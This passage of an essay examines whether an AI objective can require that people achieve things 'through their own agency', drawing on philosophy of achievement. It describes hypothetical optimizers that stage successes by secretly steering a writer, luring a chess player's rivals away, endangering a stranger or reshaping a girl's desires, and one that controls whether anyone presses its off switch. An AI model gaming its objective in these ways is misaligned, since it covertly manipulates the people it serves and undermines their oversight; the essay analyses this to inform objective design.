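# Can an optimizer be told to aim at what people achieve through their own agency?

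## What does the proposal say, and what is it for?

Some things people want depend on who brings them about. If a woman wants to have written a novel, an AI could write one in her style and on her chosen subject, but she still would not have written it. Likewise, if she wants to climb a mountain or win a chess tournament, someone else doing it for her would not give her what she wants. Philosophical theories of achievement try to explain why.

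This becomes a practical problem for anyone who builds, or imagines building, a machine that is extremely good at giving people what they want. One reply is to change the machine's target from "the novel exists" to "she wrote the novel through her own agency". It is an open question whether anyone can define the second target precisely, and whether a very capable machine would then meet it as its designers intended.

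### Scoring the end and scoring the whole course of events

We will call the would-be novelist Ruth. An *optimizer* is an agent, such as a very capable AI, that searches for the actions that score highest on some rule, called its *objective*. A *state* is the condition of the world at one moment, and a *history* is a complete course of events, including how each outcome came about.

Now compare two histories. In one, Ruth works for three years, throws away two drafts and finishes. In the other, the AI produces the same text, word for word, in an afternoon. Suppose the objective scores only the world at the end, and gives full marks for a finished novel with Ruth's name on it. Writing $\text{end}(h)$ for the final state of a history $h$, an objective of this kind has the form

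$$U(h) = V(\text{end}(h)).$$

If the two histories end in the same state they get the same score, and no choice of $V$ changes that.

In practice, leaving Ruth alone scores lower than ghostwriting, because she may give up. If she has a 0.3 probability of finishing, the expected score is 0.3 for leaving her alone and close to 1 for ghostwriting, so the optimizer ghostwrites.

The two end states differ in the records they contain. In one, Ruth remembers three years of work and has old drafts in a drawer, while in the other there are server logs. An end-state objective could reliably use these records to tell the two histories apart only if the optimizer couldn't alter them. Suppose a logbook recorded every event as it happened. If the optimizer could alter the logbook, adding a few false entries would be much easier than having Ruth spend three years on the work. The same goes for the drafts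 and, given enough capability, for Ruth's memories. If nothing could alter the logbook, scoring it would amount to scoring the history.

A purist's version of the objection is that if the laws of physics are reversible, a complete description of the final state determines everything that came before, so any ranking of histories is in principle also a ranking of final states. That's true, but it doesn't help anyone write an objective, because "Ruth wrote it" would become a condition on the exact arrangement of an astronomical number of particles.

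### The formula

For a person $p$ and an outcome $X$, the proposal is:

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } X \text{ occurs in } h \text{ and } A(p, X, h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $A(p, X, h)$ means "in $h$, $p$ brought $X$ about through their own agency". This clause is the *authorship condition*. An optimizer that is unsure which history will follow from its actions picks the action with the highest expected score. Since this objective is always 0 or 1, its expected score is the probability that both clauses hold.

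So far $A$ has no definition. Most readers have some sense of what "through her own agency" means, but an optimizer needs a condition it can evaluate on any history, including histories that nobody considered when choosing the words.

The proposal has some consequences even with the box empty. A ghostwritten novel scores 0, the same as no novel. That may be right if Ruth cares only about having written the novel herself. It would be badly wrong in medicine, where an optimizer with $X$ = "the patient recovers" would score no higher for giving the patient a cure. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in *Free to Optimize* (2009), an essay on how a much stronger agent might help weaker ones. He writes that someone trying to cure cancer has no reason to mind whether they or the AI finds the cure. So the authorship condition suits only some goods, and somebody has to decide which ones.

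If Ruth would also like a ghostwritten novel, though less than one she wrote herself, a designer could give the ghostwritten novel a partial score $g$ between 0 and 1. But this brings back the incentive to do the work for her. If the optimizer has to choose at the outset between ghostwriting and leaving Ruth alone, and she would finish with probability $q$, it ghostwrites whenever $g > q$. The people least likely to finish are therefore the first to have the work done for them.

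### Is it a legitimate objective?

The proposal is coherent in the technical sense, which means roughly that the agent's preferences don't run in circles. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with its original drink and less money. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The formula above rules out such circles because it ranks histories by giving each one a number. Under uncertainty, it takes the probability-weighted average of those numbers, as expected utility theory requires. The theory allows numbers to be assigned to whole histories as well as to final states.

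Some apparent money pumps reflect preferences about how things go, not just how they end. AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely effects of advanced AI, gives the example of an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger who bought a round trip. The passenger isn't worried. She is back where she began with less money, but that is a loss only if her final location was all she cared about.

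Economists worked on this well before AI researchers did. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argued that a person's preferences may be sensitive to the process of choice, including the identity of the chooser, and that a suitably formulated theory of maximizing can accommodate this. (Ruth's wish is purely about the identity of the chooser.) According to Sen, accommodating such preferences requires significantly modifying the regularities that standard models assume in people's choices.

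Sandbu's *Valuing Processes* (2007) examines formally how much the standard theory of choice must be modified for people who care about how an outcome arises as well as what it is. The theory's Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference says, roughly, that someone who picks $x$ when $y$ is available should not pick $y$ on another occasion when $x$ is available. A polite guest seems to break this rule if she takes an apple from a full bowl but takes nothing when only one apple is left, since "an apple" and "nothing" were on offer both times. The inconsistency goes away if we describe her options more fully, as "an apple" and "the last apple". Sandbu shows that preferences over processes still satisfy the axiom, provided certain separability conditions hold. Such preferences can therefore be consistent, but they don't automatically have all the properties usually assumed.

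### Sen's comprehensive outcomes

Sen also supplied the vocabulary that best fits the proposal. Sen (2000), in *Consequential Evaluation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes the *culmination outcome*, which is the final result regardless of how it came about, from the *comprehensive outcome*, which includes the actions and processes that led there. He later gave the example of a presidential candidate who says that what matters is to "win it fairly". The culmination outcome is that the candidate is in office, which would also be true after a stolen election. The candidate's stated goal is a comprehensive outcome, and Ruth wants one too.

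Qizilbash (2021), in *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach*, discusses several of Sen's cases that depend on this difference. In the simplest, a person on hunger strike and a person starving because there is nothing to eat may be equally malnourished. An assessment based only on nourishment rates them the same, but Sen's doesn't, because the hunger striker had a choice.

In another case, a fair process conflicts with a more equal result. Women are usually thought to have a biological advantage in life expectancy. If a woman and a man are alike in every other respect, she might expect to live to 77 and he to 71 without discrimination. With discrimination against her, both might expect to live to 74. The total is 148 years either way, but the second arrangement is more equal, so anyone who scores only the lifespans and gives some weight to equality should prefer the world with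 discrimination. As Qizilbash reads him, Sen thinks the principle of non-discrimination outweighs equality here. The process therefore reverses a ranking, whereas in the case of the two novels the end states were equal and the process only had to break a tie.

The authorship condition can do the same. Anyone who adopts the proposal accepts that the formula gives Ruth's own novel a score of 1 and the one the AI would have written a score of 0, even though hers may well be worse.

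### Are these still preferences about consequences?

There has been much confusion about whether to call the proposal "consequentialist". To clear this up, Qizilbash distinguishes narrow consequentialism, which considers only culmination outcomes, from broad consequentialism, which considers only comprehensive outcomes. The proposal is consequentialist in the broad sense, though Sen thought the question of the label uninteresting.

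AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have had much the same argument about a different good, human control over the AI. They call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people switch it off or change its goals, without resisting or manipulating them. One view is that corrigibility is nearly impossible to express as a preference purely over future states, meaning the state of the world long after the AI has acted. An AI could satisfy the preference "humans will eventually wind up in control" by taking power now and handing it back in fifty years. The preference "humans will remain in control" rules out that plan because it also covers what happens along the way. People have both kinds of preference and still invent things like rocket engines, so on this view an AI could have both and still plan competently.

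Other participants reply that a preference over trajectories (their word for histories) is still a preference over consequences. In their argument, the agent picks a policy $\pi$, a rule for what to do in each situation. Running the policy produces a history $d(\pi)$, and the objective gives the history a score $v(d(\pi))$. Whether $v$ depends on the last moment or on the whole course of events, it still scores what happens as a result of the policy, which they consider enough to make the objective consequentialist.

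The first half of the reply is about a word, and the second half matters more for Ruth. Suppose someone wants to be able to switch an AI off. They want pressing the switch to *cause* the AI to stop, and they want it to be true that the AI would have stopped if they had pressed on some other day. Ranking the history "I press the switch and the AI stops" above "I press the switch and the AI carries on" doesn't capture this preference. The ranking rewards a match between pressing and stopping, which an AI can secure by controlling whether anyone presses.

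A careless definition of authorship has the same gap. "Ruth spends three years at her desk, and at the end a novel exists" also requires only a match, so the AI could let her type for three years and then swap the file. $A$ therefore has to be about causation, and it is hard to say what caused what without saying what would have happened otherwise. A bare list of events doesn't contain that information. A history, as defined here, includes how each outcome came about, so it contains the causal facts by definition. But whoever evaluates $A$ still needs a causal model of the situation as well as a record of it.

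### How little the form guarantees

Suppose a developer says their AI has an objective over histories and so takes account of how things come about. How reassuring is that?

Being an optimizer hardly restricts what an agent does if its objective can depend on the whole history of events. For any policy, we can define an objective that gives one point at each step where the agent does what that policy would have done after the events so far, and no points otherwise. The policy gets full marks, and any agent that departs from it gets fewer. So a robot that only twitches is a perfect optimizer of some objective over histories, and so is an AI that ghostwrites Ruth's novel and then lies to her about it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which credits the alignment researcher Rohin Shah with the discussion, makes the general point that any record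 of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since the agent could have a utility function that rates that record above all others. The twitching robot may be an agent that cares about what AI Impacts calls "whole delicate histories and relationships".

Critics say this argument overlooks how AI systems come to have goals. Developers train them on results, and that training would remove any preference for elaborate, pointless histories. This seems a fair point about twitching robots, but it creates a problem for the proposal. If training on results tends to produce agents that care about results, then an authorship condition won't arise by itself. Someone has to add it deliberately, and has to know what it requires.

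The other problem is that an optimizer with an objective over histories still chooses the plan with the best expected score. Every history that passes the formula scores exactly 1, so the histories its designers pictured, in which Ruth struggles, learns and succeeds, score no higher than any other that passes. The optimizer therefore looks for the plan most likely to pass. If several are equally likely and it has other uses for its time and resources, it chooses the one that uses the least of them.

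To use invented numbers, Ruth finishes with probability 0.3 if left alone and 0.5 with a good writing teacher. The optimizer could instead pick her subject by steering what she reads, nudge her friends to praise the chapters that are going well, keep discouraging news away from her, and, on mornings when she is stuck, make sure somebody within earshot says the sentence she needs. The probability is then 0.99, and Ruth still types every word. If the wording of $A$ allows this, the optimizer will always choose it over the teacher. The result is a *staged success*, one that meets the wording of the authorship condition because someone arranged the circumstances so that it would.

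One could object that this misdescribes a well-motivated agent, but the objection only answers the worry that an AI might deceive whatever is checking on it. It doesn't address staging. A person who wants to save the rainforest would refuse a machine that made her believe she had saved it, because she wants it to actually be saved. An AI that truly cared about Ruth's authorship would likewise refuse to fake it. But the optimizer in the example deceives no checker. It sincerely pursues "Ruth wrote it through her own agency", and it understands those words a little differently from Ruth. Two people who both sincerely want to save the rainforest will also disagree when asked about twenty strange cases, and either could then do something the other thinks terrible. A powerful optimizer is likely to end up in such cases, because they include the histories that are easiest to bring about.

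### Steering, and believing that one steers

The proposal makes sense only if Ruth can have lost something even if she never finds out about the staging. If only the feeling of authorship mattered, the simplest objective would score that feeling, and an optimizer could produce it directly.

*Free to Optimize* states the other view most plainly. Yudkowsky holds that people are entitled to preferences about the world outside their heads, and that one of these may be to "really steer my own life, not just believe that I do". He compares this to wanting a love affair with another conscious being, rather than with a puppet one mistakes for a conscious being. Even if the puppet were flawless and the lover died happy, the lover would not have got what they wanted.

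This is an argument that such a preference is permissible. It isn't evidence about how many people have it, or how strongly. Still, its being permissible is enough to make the proposal worth trying to formulate, because an optimizer that serves Ruth has to serve her preferences, and she might have this one.

Yudkowsky explains how help can go wrong. By optimization he means squeezing the future into the regions that an agent ranks highly. People do this imperfectly for themselves, and a helper squeezes the same future in roughly the same direction. A human helper never squeezes very tightly. Even devoted parents can't predict their children in detail, so they leave part of the future for their children to shape, though a hundred-million-dollar trust fund can give the children little reason to try. A far more capable helper could leave nothing for the person to shape.

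He sees two dangers in that. Help can be so strong that it breaks the link between people's choices and what they end up with. People can also believe help is so reliable that they stop trying. Lying about the help might prevent the second danger, since Ruth will work as hard as ever if she doesn't know a rescue is coming. But a secret rescue still breaks the link between her choices and what she ends up with, and someone who wants real control over their life can also object to the secrecy.

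Yudkowsky also raises a possible problem for his own position. In an imagined dispute over an AI that tops up a person's earnings to exactly a million dollars, one side ends up caring about how the AI reached its decision as well as what it did. If that concern is reasonable, the history that $A$ has to examine includes the optimizer's own reasoning. He tentatively suggests a world of stable rules that people can learn and use for themselves, which would not require an optimizer to score anyone's authorship.

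The formula does express that aim, but it can't be used until $A$ is defined. Ruth has still written her novel if a good editor helped her, but not if a ghostwriter wrote it for her. The definition must distinguish these cases, be precise enough for an optimizer to score, and remain correct even after something much cleverer than the people who wrote it has searched for the easiest way to satisfy it.

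## When is a success the person's own?

*Succeeding Competently* (von Kriegstein, 2019) compares Warren Buffett with a lottery winner. Both put money down and got far more back, but plenty of people write about Buffett's achievements, while nobody thinks winning the lottery is an achievement. Philosophers of achievement often approach authorship by asking what separates an achievement from luck, and their answers are natural candidates for $A$. But an answer that rules out lottery wins may still fail when someone has secretly arranged the success, because hidden help is not luck.

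### Bradford's analysis

The most developed account is in Bradford's *Achievement*. She says an achievement consists of a process and the product it leads to. Sometimes the product is separate from the process, like the novel that results from writing, and sometimes it is the activity itself, as when someone runs a marathon. An acorn's growth into an oak also has a process and a product but isn't an achievement, so Bradford also requires that the process be difficult and that it competently cause the product.

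Difficulty explains why climbing Everest is an achievement and taking a helicopter to the top isn't. Difficulty varies with the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people. Bradford measures difficulty by effort, and as von Kriegstein explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016), she counts only effort above a certain intensity. Without that threshold, an activity that took almost no effort at any moment could count as more difficult than an hour of intense exertion if it lasted long enough.

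Effort alone doesn't make a success one's own. Hassan (2015), in another review of the book, describes an archer who attempts a hard shot and shoots badly, but the wind carries the arrow onto the bull's-eye. She tried to do something difficult and it happened, but we still wouldn't call it an achievement. Shooting well isn't enough either. In a variant that Kelp discusses in *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology* (2011), one gust blows a good shot off course and another blows it back. The archer acted competently and her action caused the hit, but the arrow would have missed without the second gust. This is why Bradford requires the process to *competently cause* the product, which means the competence must be part of how the process causes the product.

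Under her definition, which Forsberg and Skelton quote in *Achievement and Enhancement* (2019), someone competently causes an outcome by doing something if doing it causes the outcome and if, at some point while doing it, they have enough justified true beliefs about how it does so. The beliefs mustn't be true by accident. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, gives the example of a man who sees a sheep-shaped object in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. There is one, but it is hidden behind the object. His belief is justified and true, but he doesn't know that there is a sheep. Philosophers call cases like this Gettier cases.

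Competence comes in degrees, roughly as follows:

$$\text{degree of competence} = \frac{\text{weight of the justified true beliefs the person has}}{\text{weight of all those there are to have}}$$

A belief weighs more if it covers more of the causal chain. The belief "these turns will get me to the station" weighs more than "moving my foot will press the pedal". The bad archer believes her aim will bring the arrow to the target. She is wrong about most of the chain, so the hit is not her achievement.

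### Does competence consist in knowledge?

von Kriegstein has two objections, both about driving. Rudy is a good driver who thinks that his car runs on AA batteries. Suppose that everything there is to know about his journey weighs 10 and that Rudy knows 8 of it, so his competence is 0.8. If the workings of the engine weigh 1, a lesson on engines takes him to 0.9. Bradford accepts that he would then be a more competent driver. But he would drive exactly as before, and no examiner gives extra marks for knowing about pistons. His friend Ben has the opposite problem. Ben knows all there is to know about cars, roads and the route, and has never sat in a car. He would score 1, and nobody should let him drive.

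Bradford allows that practical know-how, or an understanding of what one is doing, might take the place of beliefs. That would deal with Ben's case, but it leaves open what know-how is, and an optimizer needs to be able to score it.

Hurka's simpler condition is that a person must have a justified belief that they will reach their goal. Rudy has one and Ben doesn't, so the condition classifies both drivers correctly. Von Kriegstein replies with two graduate students who fail the condition, though their doctorates are surely achievements. Karl thinks little of his own abilities, but he starts a doctorate because he loves philosophy and can afford it, and he turns out to be one of the best students his department has had in years. He never believed he would succeed. His cousin Carla is just as good, but senior philosophers have always told her that she isn't, so she wouldn't have been justified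 in believing that she would succeed.

Von Kriegstein argues that Rudy's ability to drive justifies his expectation that he will arrive, and that the expectation doesn't make him able to drive. A condition based on that expectation therefore substitutes a symptom of competence for competence itself.

### Making success likely

Von Kriegstein's own proposal starts with the requirement that a person's actions make her success likely. By this he means that, given what she did, she succeeds in most nearby possible worlds, or most of the ways things could easily have gone.

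Tony wants to rescue his friend Kyle's business, and he orders ten thousand litres of beer from a brewery without knowing that Kyle owns it. His order made the rescue likely, but he didn't achieve it. So von Kriegstein counts an action toward an achievement only if the person does it for the sake of the goal or is aware that it helps.

Felix is a harder case. He wants to be a millionaire by 24 and starts an online dating site. It does well until the army, which has been planning a coup for years, takes power and shuts down the internet for six months. The generals then compensate everyone who ran a successful online business, as they had always intended, and Felix gets his million. His work made it likely from the start that he would succeed, and that he would succeed in this way. Yet the million hardly seems like his achievement. Rudy also has false beliefs about how his actions work, but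 correcting them would give him no reason to drive differently, whereas knowing about the coup would have given Felix good reason to change his plan.

The final condition therefore has two clauses:

1. Given what she does in pursuit of the goal, it comes about in the actual world and in most nearby ones.
2. She has good reason to think that her actions make success likely, and she has overlooked no event that would have removed this reason had she foreseen it.

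An overlooked event does no harm, however, if another event would have restored her reason had she known of it. Von Kriegstein has in mind a government that bans someone's business and a court that immediately strikes down the ban. Read literally, this exception also seems to cover Felix, because the generals' handout would have restored his reason to carry on. Von Kriegstein means to exclude Felix because he foresaw neither event, but the wording doesn't exclude him.

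Bradford rejects all conditions based on nearby worlds. Developing penicillin involved a lot of luck, as does winning a race against many excellent runners, but both are achievements. Von Kriegstein prefers to reply that competence comes in degrees. The winner of a close race then scores lower on competence but can make up for it on difficulty.

### Difficulty, or the limits of a capacity?

Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, keeps competent causation but replaces the difficulty requirement. On her account, an achievement must test the limit of one of the person's capacities, such as reasoning, creativity or physical ability.

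One objection to Bradford's view is that some achievements take little effort. A violinist who has trained for years may play a very hard piece with ease, and the ease shows how far he has developed his skill. Bradford has to say that the performance is no achievement for him, though it would be for most talented violinists.

The other concerns obstacles. Hirji adapts an example from Virginia Woolf, in which William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William gets an education and time to write, and produces classics. Judith is kept busy with housework, forced into marriage, and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If effort sets the value of an achievement, Judith's hardships make her achievement more valuable than the better poems she could have written without them. Hirji answers that Judith shows impressive strength of will, which is an achievement, but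 her circumstances deprive her of the creative achievement she was capable of.

Hassan draws a related distinction between difficulty that belongs to a task and difficulty that gets in the way of it. Pole-vaulters raise the bar to make their event harder, but they don't remove their own fingers. An objective that rewarded both kinds of difficulty would give the AI a reason to make Ruth's life harder, for example by burning down her house.

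### Success because of ability

Philosophers face a parallel problem with knowledge, since a lucky guess can be true without being knowledge, just as a lucky shot can hit its target without being an achievement. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A belief can be *accurate* (true), *adroit* (skilfully formed) and *apt* (true because it was skilfully formed), and he defines knowledge as apt belief. Greco similarly holds that a person knows something when their ability explains why they got it right.

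As Bradford points out, the view that knowledge is a kind of achievement can't be combined with her analysis without circularity, because her analysis makes knowledge a requirement for achievement. But we can still use the phrase "because of ability" in the authorship condition without accepting that theory of knowledge.

Greco defines an ability as a high rate of success across nearby worlds, in suitable conditions. Von Kriegstein objects that an achievement doesn't require a stable ability. He imagines a baseball pitcher with poor control and a record of failing under pressure, who at a decisive moment throws three excellent curveballs and strikes the batter out. That was an achievement, though he would usually have failed. The same would go for Ruth if she could write only one good novel, because what matters is the competence she shows on this occasion.

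Greco also holds that what counts as *the* explanation of an event depends partly on what is normal and on the interests of whoever is asking. Von Kriegstein replies that Charlemagne's conquest of Saxony can't be an achievement in one conversation and not in another. An optimizer would need a fixed standard too, or its score would depend on who was asking.

### A thermometer and a hidden helper

Pritchard describes a case that separates luck from authorship. Temp learns the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its reading fluctuates at random, but a person hidden in the room controls the heating. Whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, this helper brings the room to the temperature it shows, so Temp's beliefs are always true.

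Temp's beliefs aren't true by luck, because the helper guarantees that they are true. Yet Temp doesn't know the temperature. Pritchard says these beliefs have the wrong direction of fit, because the facts follow the beliefs when the beliefs ought to follow the facts. He concludes that the problem can't be identified by any condition about how easily a belief could have been false. Such conditions require only that belief and fact match across a range of cases, and the helper makes them match in every case.

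Suppose a hidden helper moves an archer's target to wherever each arrow is heading. The archer tries hard and aims badly, but always hits.

Her success meets Hurka's condition, because after enough hits she has a justified belief that she will hit again. It also meets von Kriegstein's condition, taken literally, because the helper is present in nearby possible worlds too, so her shooting makes a hit likely. She has overlooked her bad aim, but the helper's presence would have restored her confidence, so the exception that lets Felix qualify also applies to her. If competence comes in degrees, she counts as almost fully competent. She even has an ability by Greco's definition, if the helper counts as part of her normal conditions.

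Bradford's condition does exclude the case, but only because the archer is wrong about how her arrows come to hit. If someone told her about the helper, she would have true beliefs about the whole causal chain, and the target would still move to meet her arrows. Only the difficulty requirement could then exclude the hit, because hitting is now easy. Hirji keeps competent causation, so her account depends on the archer's ignorance in the same way.

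"Because of ability" fares best. The helper explains the archer's hits and her skill doesn't, whether or not she knows about the help. How strictly to read the phrase is disputed. Pritchard adopts a weaker version, on which a person's success need only be creditable to their abilities "to a significant degree". His reason is the case of Jenny, who asks a stranger for directions in an unfamiliar city. Most of the credit for her true belief belongs to the stranger, but she chose a sensible person to ask, and she now knows the way. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argues that Pritchard's condition doesn't guarantee the right direction of fit, which it was added to do. Temp uses his good eyesight to read the dial, so his true beliefs might also count as creditable to his abilities to a significant degree.

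There is less reason to weaken the phrase "through their own agency" when it comes to authorship. Someone who gets a crossword answer from a friend knows the answer but hasn't solved the clue.

### When does help take the credit?

Some help works differently from the moving target, and philosophers have discussed it mostly in connection with drugs and implants that enhance healthy people. Sandel writes that as the role of enhancement grows, our admiration "shifts from the player to his pharmacist". The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, worried that a runner on steroids becomes a "passive recipient" of outside agents.

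Forsberg and Skelton examine whether enhancement removes an activity's difficulty, interferes with the person's causal role, or takes away the achievement's value. They find that it can do some damage in particular cases, but that enhancement as such poses no special threat, since running shoes and tutors also reduce effort.

Two cases show how a person's effort affects whether a success is their own. Nigel takes a drug that lets him play Paganini's caprices without effort, and on Bradford's account he loses an achievement he might otherwise have had. Susan takes a drug to help her concentrate, but she still studies very hard to become a physicist, so that remains her achievement, though perhaps a lesser one.

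In two further cases, the answer depends on whether the person knows about the help. Larry wants to give to effective charities but tends to choose ones that merely make him feel good. Peter secretly corrects this by putting a drug in Larry's tea. Forsberg and Skelton think that Larry probably doesn't competently cause the results, because he doesn't know what is motivating him. Bill has an implant that weakens his parochial beliefs about whom he should help. He chose it, understands what it does and still has to work at giving more, so the achievement can be his.

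Whether Larry satisfies Bradford's condition depends on where the causal chain begins. Bradford's definition concerns beliefs about how an action causes its outcome, and Larry may be right about everything that happens after he decides to donate. He is wrong only about why he decided. If the chain starts with his decision, the drug lies outside it and he satisfies the condition. Secret help that influences people's choices could therefore pass a test that rules out help from a moving target.

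Credit for a success can also be shared. Forsberg and Skelton imagine a swimmer with surgically added fins who trains intensely but doesn't understand how the fins work. Her speed may be an achievement of her and the designers as a group, rather than of any one person. That is often a good result, but $A(p, X, h)$ is about a single person, and Ruth doesn't want to be one contributor among many to her own novel.

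Some critics of enhancement would say that even a well-informed, hard-working user is less of a cause of her success than the drug is. Forsberg and Skelton find this obscure, since it seems to require separating a person from her own capacities. Their objection is reasonable for drugs that improve what someone can do. The moving target is different because it doesn't improve the archer's aim. A writing teacher makes Ruth more competent, and she uses that competence to write the book, whereas if a ghostwriter writes it, her competence makes no difference to the text.

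### A first draft

The best draft these accounts support combines Bradford's difficulty with the idea of success because of ability:

$$A(p, X, h) \iff \text{in } h,\ X \text{ was difficult, and } X \text{ came about because of } p\text{'s competence}$$

Only obstacles that belong to the task should count towards making it "difficult". Tasks that most people would fail at should also count as difficult, even if the person does them effortlessly, as the violinist does. "Competence" means the skill the person uses on this occasion, including what she has learned from others. "Because of" means that this skill is the main explanation of $X$, by a standard that doesn't depend on who is asking.

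Both halves are necessary. If Ruth chooses and briefs a ghostwriter well, the novel exists because of her competence, but getting a novel that way isn't difficult. If she writes the novel herself and the AI swaps the file at the end, she has done something difficult, but the finished text doesn't come from her skill. With a good editor she satisfies both, as long as her own skill accounts for most of the book.

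## How could a success be staged?

In the film *The Truman Show* (1998), a television studio adopts a baby, Truman Burbank, and raises him on an enormous soundstage that he believes is an ordinary island town. Everyone he knows is an actor. The show's creator, Christof, controls the weather and nearly everything else that happens there.

Truman still acts and decides for himself when he goes to work or gets married, but the producers fix what he has to choose from and some of his feelings about it. They meant him to fall in love with Meryl. When he fell for an extra named Sylvia instead, they removed her from the set, and he ended up marrying Meryl. To keep him on the island, they staged his father's death in a boating accident, which left him afraid of water, and had the cast warn him about the dangers of travel.

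In the end Truman sails away anyway. Christof sends a storm that nearly drowns him, but Truman keeps going until his boat hits the wall of the set, and he finds the exit. The escape was difficult and came about because of Truman's own competence, so it meets our first-draft authorship condition, as it seems it should.

Now suppose Christof had decided that an escape would make the best finale, and had set the storm at the greatest strength he knew Truman would survive. Truman does the same things in the same wind, so under the first draft this escape is his too. But this time he gets out because Christof planned it. The two versions differ only in how Christof chose the strength of the storm, which the first draft leaves out. An optimizer told to get Truman out "through his own agency" would produce the second version.

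### Ways to arrange a win

Some of the tools for staging a success already exist in video games, where designers call them dynamic difficulty adjustment. Designers mostly use them to keep players from getting bored or frustrated, but an optimizer could use them to meet an authorship condition.

An optimizer could stage a success by weakening the opposition. The best board-game programs beat every human, so playing them isn't much fun. In *Minibal*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) built a program that aims for a close game. Their first version tried to finish as near to a draw as possible, but it lost far too often, so the next version aims for the smallest win it can get. They don't want to hand out artificial victories, but reversing the sign of the score would make the program aim for the smallest possible loss, which would let the human win narrowly.

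Suppose Ines, a club chess player, beats the reversed program. Her win probably wouldn't count under the first draft, because the program fits its mistakes to hers and she would have won however she played, as with the archery target that moves to meet the arrow. But a subtler optimizer could get Ines's two strongest rivals invited to a better tournament on the same weekend as hers. If she then wins, her win counts under the first draft, because everyone she faces is trying to win and she beats them by playing better.

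The optimizer could also set the difficulty just above the required threshold. *Atari Games Challenge* (2026) distinguishes objective difficulty, the player's probability of failing, from subjective difficulty, how players judge their own performance. The first draft instead counts a task as difficult if most people would fail at it. Suppose a man wants to climb a hard route. The AI finds one that barely earns the grade "hard" and whose hardest move is easy for anyone with unusually long arms, which he has.

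A fixed yardstick helps a little. *Beyond Asking* (2026) describes a system that infers a player's profile from behaviour and builds game levels to suit. To tell whether it is matching the player or merely making the game easier, it scores each level's content against a standard level:

$$D = \sigma\big(w_1 \ln(a_1/s_1) + w_2 \ln(a_2/s_2) + \dots\big)$$

Here $a_1$ is the amount of some feature, such as enemy fire, $s_1$ is the amount in the standard level, and $w_1$ is the feature's weight. The other terms cover other features in the same way. The function $\sigma$ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The standard level scores 0.5, and a level that differs only in having twice as much of a feature with weight 1 scores about 0.67. The designers fix the weights in advance and don't fit them to predict who will succeed, so the system can't lower the difficulty unnoticed. But an optimizer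 could still search for a level with a high $D$ that happens to suit this player, as the climb suits the man with long arms.

If there is no suitable problem, the optimizer can create one. Suppose a nurse has always hoped to save a stranger's life. The optimizer arranges for a man to choke at the next table while she is having lunch. Her skill saves him, and most people in the restaurant wouldn't have known what to do. The first draft therefore counts the rescue as her achievement, which gives the optimizer a reason to put people in danger.

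A system can also stage a success by timing it. Most online games pair players of similar skill. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, proposed pairing them in whatever way keeps the most people playing. In data from a popular Electronic Arts game, 5.1% of players who had just lost three matches in a row stopped playing for the next week. After two losses and then a win, the figure was at most 2.7%, lower than the 3.7% after three wins. These averages don't prove that a well-timed win keeps anyone playing, but the proposed system would act on such patterns. It predicts each match's result from the players' skill, estimates how likely each player is to quit afterwards, and picks the pairings with the lowest total risk of quitting. Chen and colleagues tested it only in simulation. Such a system may pair a player on a losing streak with someone she can beat because it predicts that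 a win would make her less likely to quit, though she still has to win the match herself.

A game can also time success to suit a story. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes a design in which a struggling player gets only limited relief when the plot is meant to fall, and much more when it is meant to rise.

Finally, the optimizer can change what the person wants. Suppose a girl hopes to become a violinist but has far more talent for running. The AI shows her films about great runners and gets people she admires to come to her races. At seventeen she wants to win the regional 5,000 metres, and after years of training she does. If $X$ is defined as whatever she currently wants, changing her mind may be the easiest step in the plan. Fixing $X$ at the start would prevent this, but then the AI would keep pushing her toward the violin even if she lost interest on her own.

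All these methods change something before or during the attempt. An optimizer might also keep help ready and never use it, which raises separate problems.

### A tournament in numbers

Suppose Ines wants to win her club championship, and the AI has three plans. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Chance that she wins | Does the first draft count the win as hers? | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
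| Fair contest | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Rigged contest (the AI lures her two strongest rivals away) | 0.97 | Yes | 0.97 |
| Gift (the AI alters the recorded results) | 1.0 | No | 0 |

The AI picks the rigged contest, whereas without an authorship condition it would have picked the gift. This change may not be good for Ines. She would notice if the club gave her a trophy for games she had lost, but she may never find out why her rivals stayed away.

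We can tighten the condition by adding that the AI must not influence who enters. The rigged contest then scores 0, and the fair contest is the best of the three plans. But the AI might find a fourth plan, such as getting the organizers to schedule her hardest games late in the evening, when those opponents play badly, which gives her a 0.9 chance. If we forbid that as well, it will look for a fifth. The AI always takes the permitted plan with the highest chance of success, so it chooses the fair contest only if the condition excludes every plan that gives her more than a 0.5 chance. That would also exclude a month with a good coach, which raises her chance to 0.6 and which nobody wants to forbid.

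A partial penalty runs into the same trouble as the partial score for a ghostwritten novel. If a rigged win is worth a fraction $r$ of a fully authored one, the AI will still rig the contest, even with the coach available, when

$$0.97\,r > 0.6,$$

which means whenever $r$ is above about 0.62. A designer who thought the rigged win was "mostly hers" and set $r$ at 0.7 would get a rigged tournament.

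Or we could use the objective kind of difficulty and require that Ines have at least a 0.4 chance of failing. Luring away both rivals now makes the contest too easy, so the AI lures away just enough of the competition to raise her chance of winning to 0.6, the same chance the coach would have given her. The two plans have the same score. If the AI has other uses for its time, it will message one rival, because that takes less time than a month of lessons.

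### Choosing the situation by forecast

That last requirement also depends on whose estimate of her chances we use. Suppose the organizers could run the championship in ten ways, with different start times, seating and orders of opponents. All ten are perfectly ordinary, and as far as any organizer can tell, Ines has a 0.5 chance in each. But the AI can forecast what she and her opponents would freely do in each one. If the ten results are independent of one another, the chance that she wins in at least one arrangement is

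$$1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 0.999.$$

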